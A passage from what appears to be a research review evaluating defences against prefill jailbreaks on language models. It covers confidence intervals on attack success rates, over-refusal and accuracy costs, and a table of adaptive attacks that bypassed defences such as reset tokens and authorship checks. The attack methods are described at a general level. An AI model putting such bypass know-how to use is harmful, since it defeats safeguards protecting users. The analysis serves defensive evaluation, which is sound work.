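| 159 | 1.9% | Yang and colleagues' HarmBench set |
| 313 | 1.0% | Yang and colleagues' StrongREJECT set |

Zero successes in 100 tests is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Wang and colleagues, who studied whether models recognise inserted text, put 95% Wilson intervals around their rates, including the rates of false alarms on untouched replies. For zero successes, the upper end of a Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96, which gives 3.7% for 100 tests. This is a little higher than the figure in the table because the interval allows for error in both directions.

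Small differences between defences are often due to chance. With a short prefill on Llama-3.1-8B, J-Anchor let through three of the 313 StrongREJECT attacks and the probe from Any-Depth Alignment let through one. If the two defences were equally good, four successful attacks would split at least this unevenly more than 60% of the time.

Chance also affects which settings researchers choose when they compare them on the test set, as Deng and colleagues did. They tried four strengths of Head Competition Steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat, got success rates of 20%, 14%, 11% and 15% on JailbreakBench, and reported the 11%. With 100 requests, the gap between 11% and 15% could easily be due to chance, so a different set of requests might have favoured another setting.

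These calculations also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. A larger sample narrows the uncertainty about one kind of prefill but adds no information about kinds the researchers left out.

### Four kinds of cost

A defence can make a model refuse harmless requests, answer less accurately, use more computation or fail to continue harmless prefills. These effects need separate tests, because a model can do badly on one and well on the others.

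Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and instruction-following but not how often their steered model refuses harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals and computation. Yang and colleagues measured refusals and accuracy but gave no timings for J-Anchor.

The accuracy tests are often too small to detect a modest drop. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B with J-Anchor scored 81% when answers had to match the reference exactly and 87% when DeepSeek judged whether they were equivalent. The undefended model scored 84% with DeepSeek as judge. On a test of this size, chance can move a score of 84% by about seven points in either direction, so neither figure shows that J-Anchor changed the model's ability.

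None of these studies tests whether a defended model correctly continues a harmless prefill. J-Anchor's correction is strongest while the model processes a prefill, but Yang and colleagues' over-refusal tests include no prefill, so they never test that stage. When Yang and colleagues limited the correction to the prefill on Qwen3.5-4B, the refusal rate on OKTest was 11.7%, the same as with no defence, because there was no prefill for the correction to act on.

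J-Anchor's gate would probably stay closed for most harmless prefills, such as the opening of a JSON record in a product catalogue. But some harmless requests that sound alarming do open it, so a security engineer who starts the reply with an opening brace might get a refusal in the middle of a record.

Two studies come closer to testing whether a defended model still completes useful prefills. Kwon applied the same cooperative opening to harmless requests and counted refusals, but did not check whether the model completed a useful prefill. Struppek and colleagues prefilled answers to harmless mathematics and science questions from MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and compared accuracy with and without the prefill. They used GPT-5 Mini to write the openings because the uncensored models that had written the harmful ones often failed on mathematics. Their models had no added defence, so the experiment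 does not show how a defence would affect the completion of these prefills.

The two could be combined. Write U for the undefended model's accuracy and D for the defended model's. The loss due to the defence's handling of prefills is then

(D with prefill − D without) − (U with prefill − U without)

With invented figures, suppose the undefended model scores 90% without a prefill and 92% with one, while the defended model scores 90% and 70%. The prefill raises the undefended model's score by 2 points and lowers the defended model's by 20, so the defence causes a loss of 22 points that a test without prefills would not show. Besides accuracy, the test should check that the reply fits onto the text the developer supplied, because a model that ignores the opening brace and starts again may give the right answer and still break the program that expected the rest of the record.

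### A million requests

The attack success rate (ASR) is a percentage of attacks, while the over-refusal rate is a percentage of harmless requests, and the two groups can differ enormously in size. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks and the rest are harmless. A defence that cuts the ASR from 65% to 1% and raises the over-refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points would stop 64 more attacks and refuse about 1,000 more harmless requests.

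Harmful answers prevented: 100 × (0.65 − 0.01) = 64

Added wrongful refusals: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The service refuses about 16 more harmless requests for every harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they are rude jokes. The balance also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, the same defence would prevent 6,400 harmful answers and refuse about 990 more harmless requests.

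This defence also adds computation to every request. If it ran the model three times per token, as the undistilled version of Head Competition Steering does, the added computation would equal that of two million extra requests, or about 31,000 for each harmful answer prevented.

It would be wrong to take the over-refusal rate for such a calculation straight from XSTest. Its authors chose prompts that sound dangerous, and most people ask about recipes, spreadsheets and homework. If a share s of traffic resembles XSTest, the overall increase in refusals is

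s × (increase on XSTest) + (1 − s) × (increase on other requests)

J-Anchor raised Gemma 4's refusals on XSTest by four percentage points. At that rate, a million requests would produce 40,000 more refusals. If only 1% of the requests resemble XSTest and the defence doesn't affect refusals on the rest, the increase would be 400. On a service for security engineers, where half the questions might sound alarming, it would be 20,000.

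XSTest is also too small for this purpose. It has 250 harmless prompts, so one extra refusal moves the rate by 0.4 points, four times the increase in the example. A provider would need about 3,000 ordinary requests with no added refusals to rule out an increase of 0.1 points with 95% confidence. Measurements like Anthropic's trial of its classifiers on a month of real traffic can detect changes this small.

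### Attackers who know the defence

The rates above come from particular attacks, most of which existed before the defence did. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and then looks for its weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 defences, including Circuit Breakers. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. The low figures for Circuit Breakers at the start of this section don't conflict with that result, because they came from fixed prefills.

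Several defences in the earlier sections have faced at least one attack designed around them.

| Defence | Result against an attack designed for it |
|---|---|
| Reset token, Llama-3-8B | 21.0% of attacks succeeded |
| Training on "sorry" at every position | Every reply was safe |
| Training with planted reasoning (RECAP) | Protection held against two attacks |
| Drafting an answer and checking it | Unsafe replies rose from 3.7% to 7.4% |
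| Ten independent refusal directions | ASR on plain requests rose from 0% to 1% |
| Asking the model who wrote a passage | Detection fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen |

In every row, the people who built or proposed the defence also designed the attack. This is much better than no adaptive test, but they have less reason than an outsider to keep trying after a first failure. A tailored attack may also not be the strongest one, since AutoDAN, which was not adapted to the reset token, did better than the attack designed for that token.

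Edelman and colleagues' role probe caught the forgeries that had fooled the model when it was asked about authorship. This was only a partial test, because the forgeries were designed to defeat that questioning, not the probe. Zhang and colleagues tested their own probe against a stronger kind of attacker, one who fine-tunes the model on harmful replies. The probe still stopped about 90% of prefills on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. This test was also partial, because the fine-tuning targeted the model's refusals and did not reward the model for evading the probe.

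J-Anchor has not been tested against an attacker who knew how it works. In Yang and colleagues' multi-turn test, the attacking model adjusted to the defended model's replies, which makes it a better test, but the attacker had no other information about the defence. Deng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Head Competition Steering, and Gautam and colleagues report none on the prefill version of consistency training.

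Anthropic's human testers could change their approach whenever the system refused them. This was the largest testing effort of its kind in the evidence here, though it wasn't specific to prefills.

The effectiveness of an interface rule depends less on what the attacker knows. Someone who has read Anthropic's documentation still can't make the server accept an unfinished reply, and has to use a different attack, such as inventing earlier turns. The relevant test for such a rule is how well those other attacks work once prefills are blocked.
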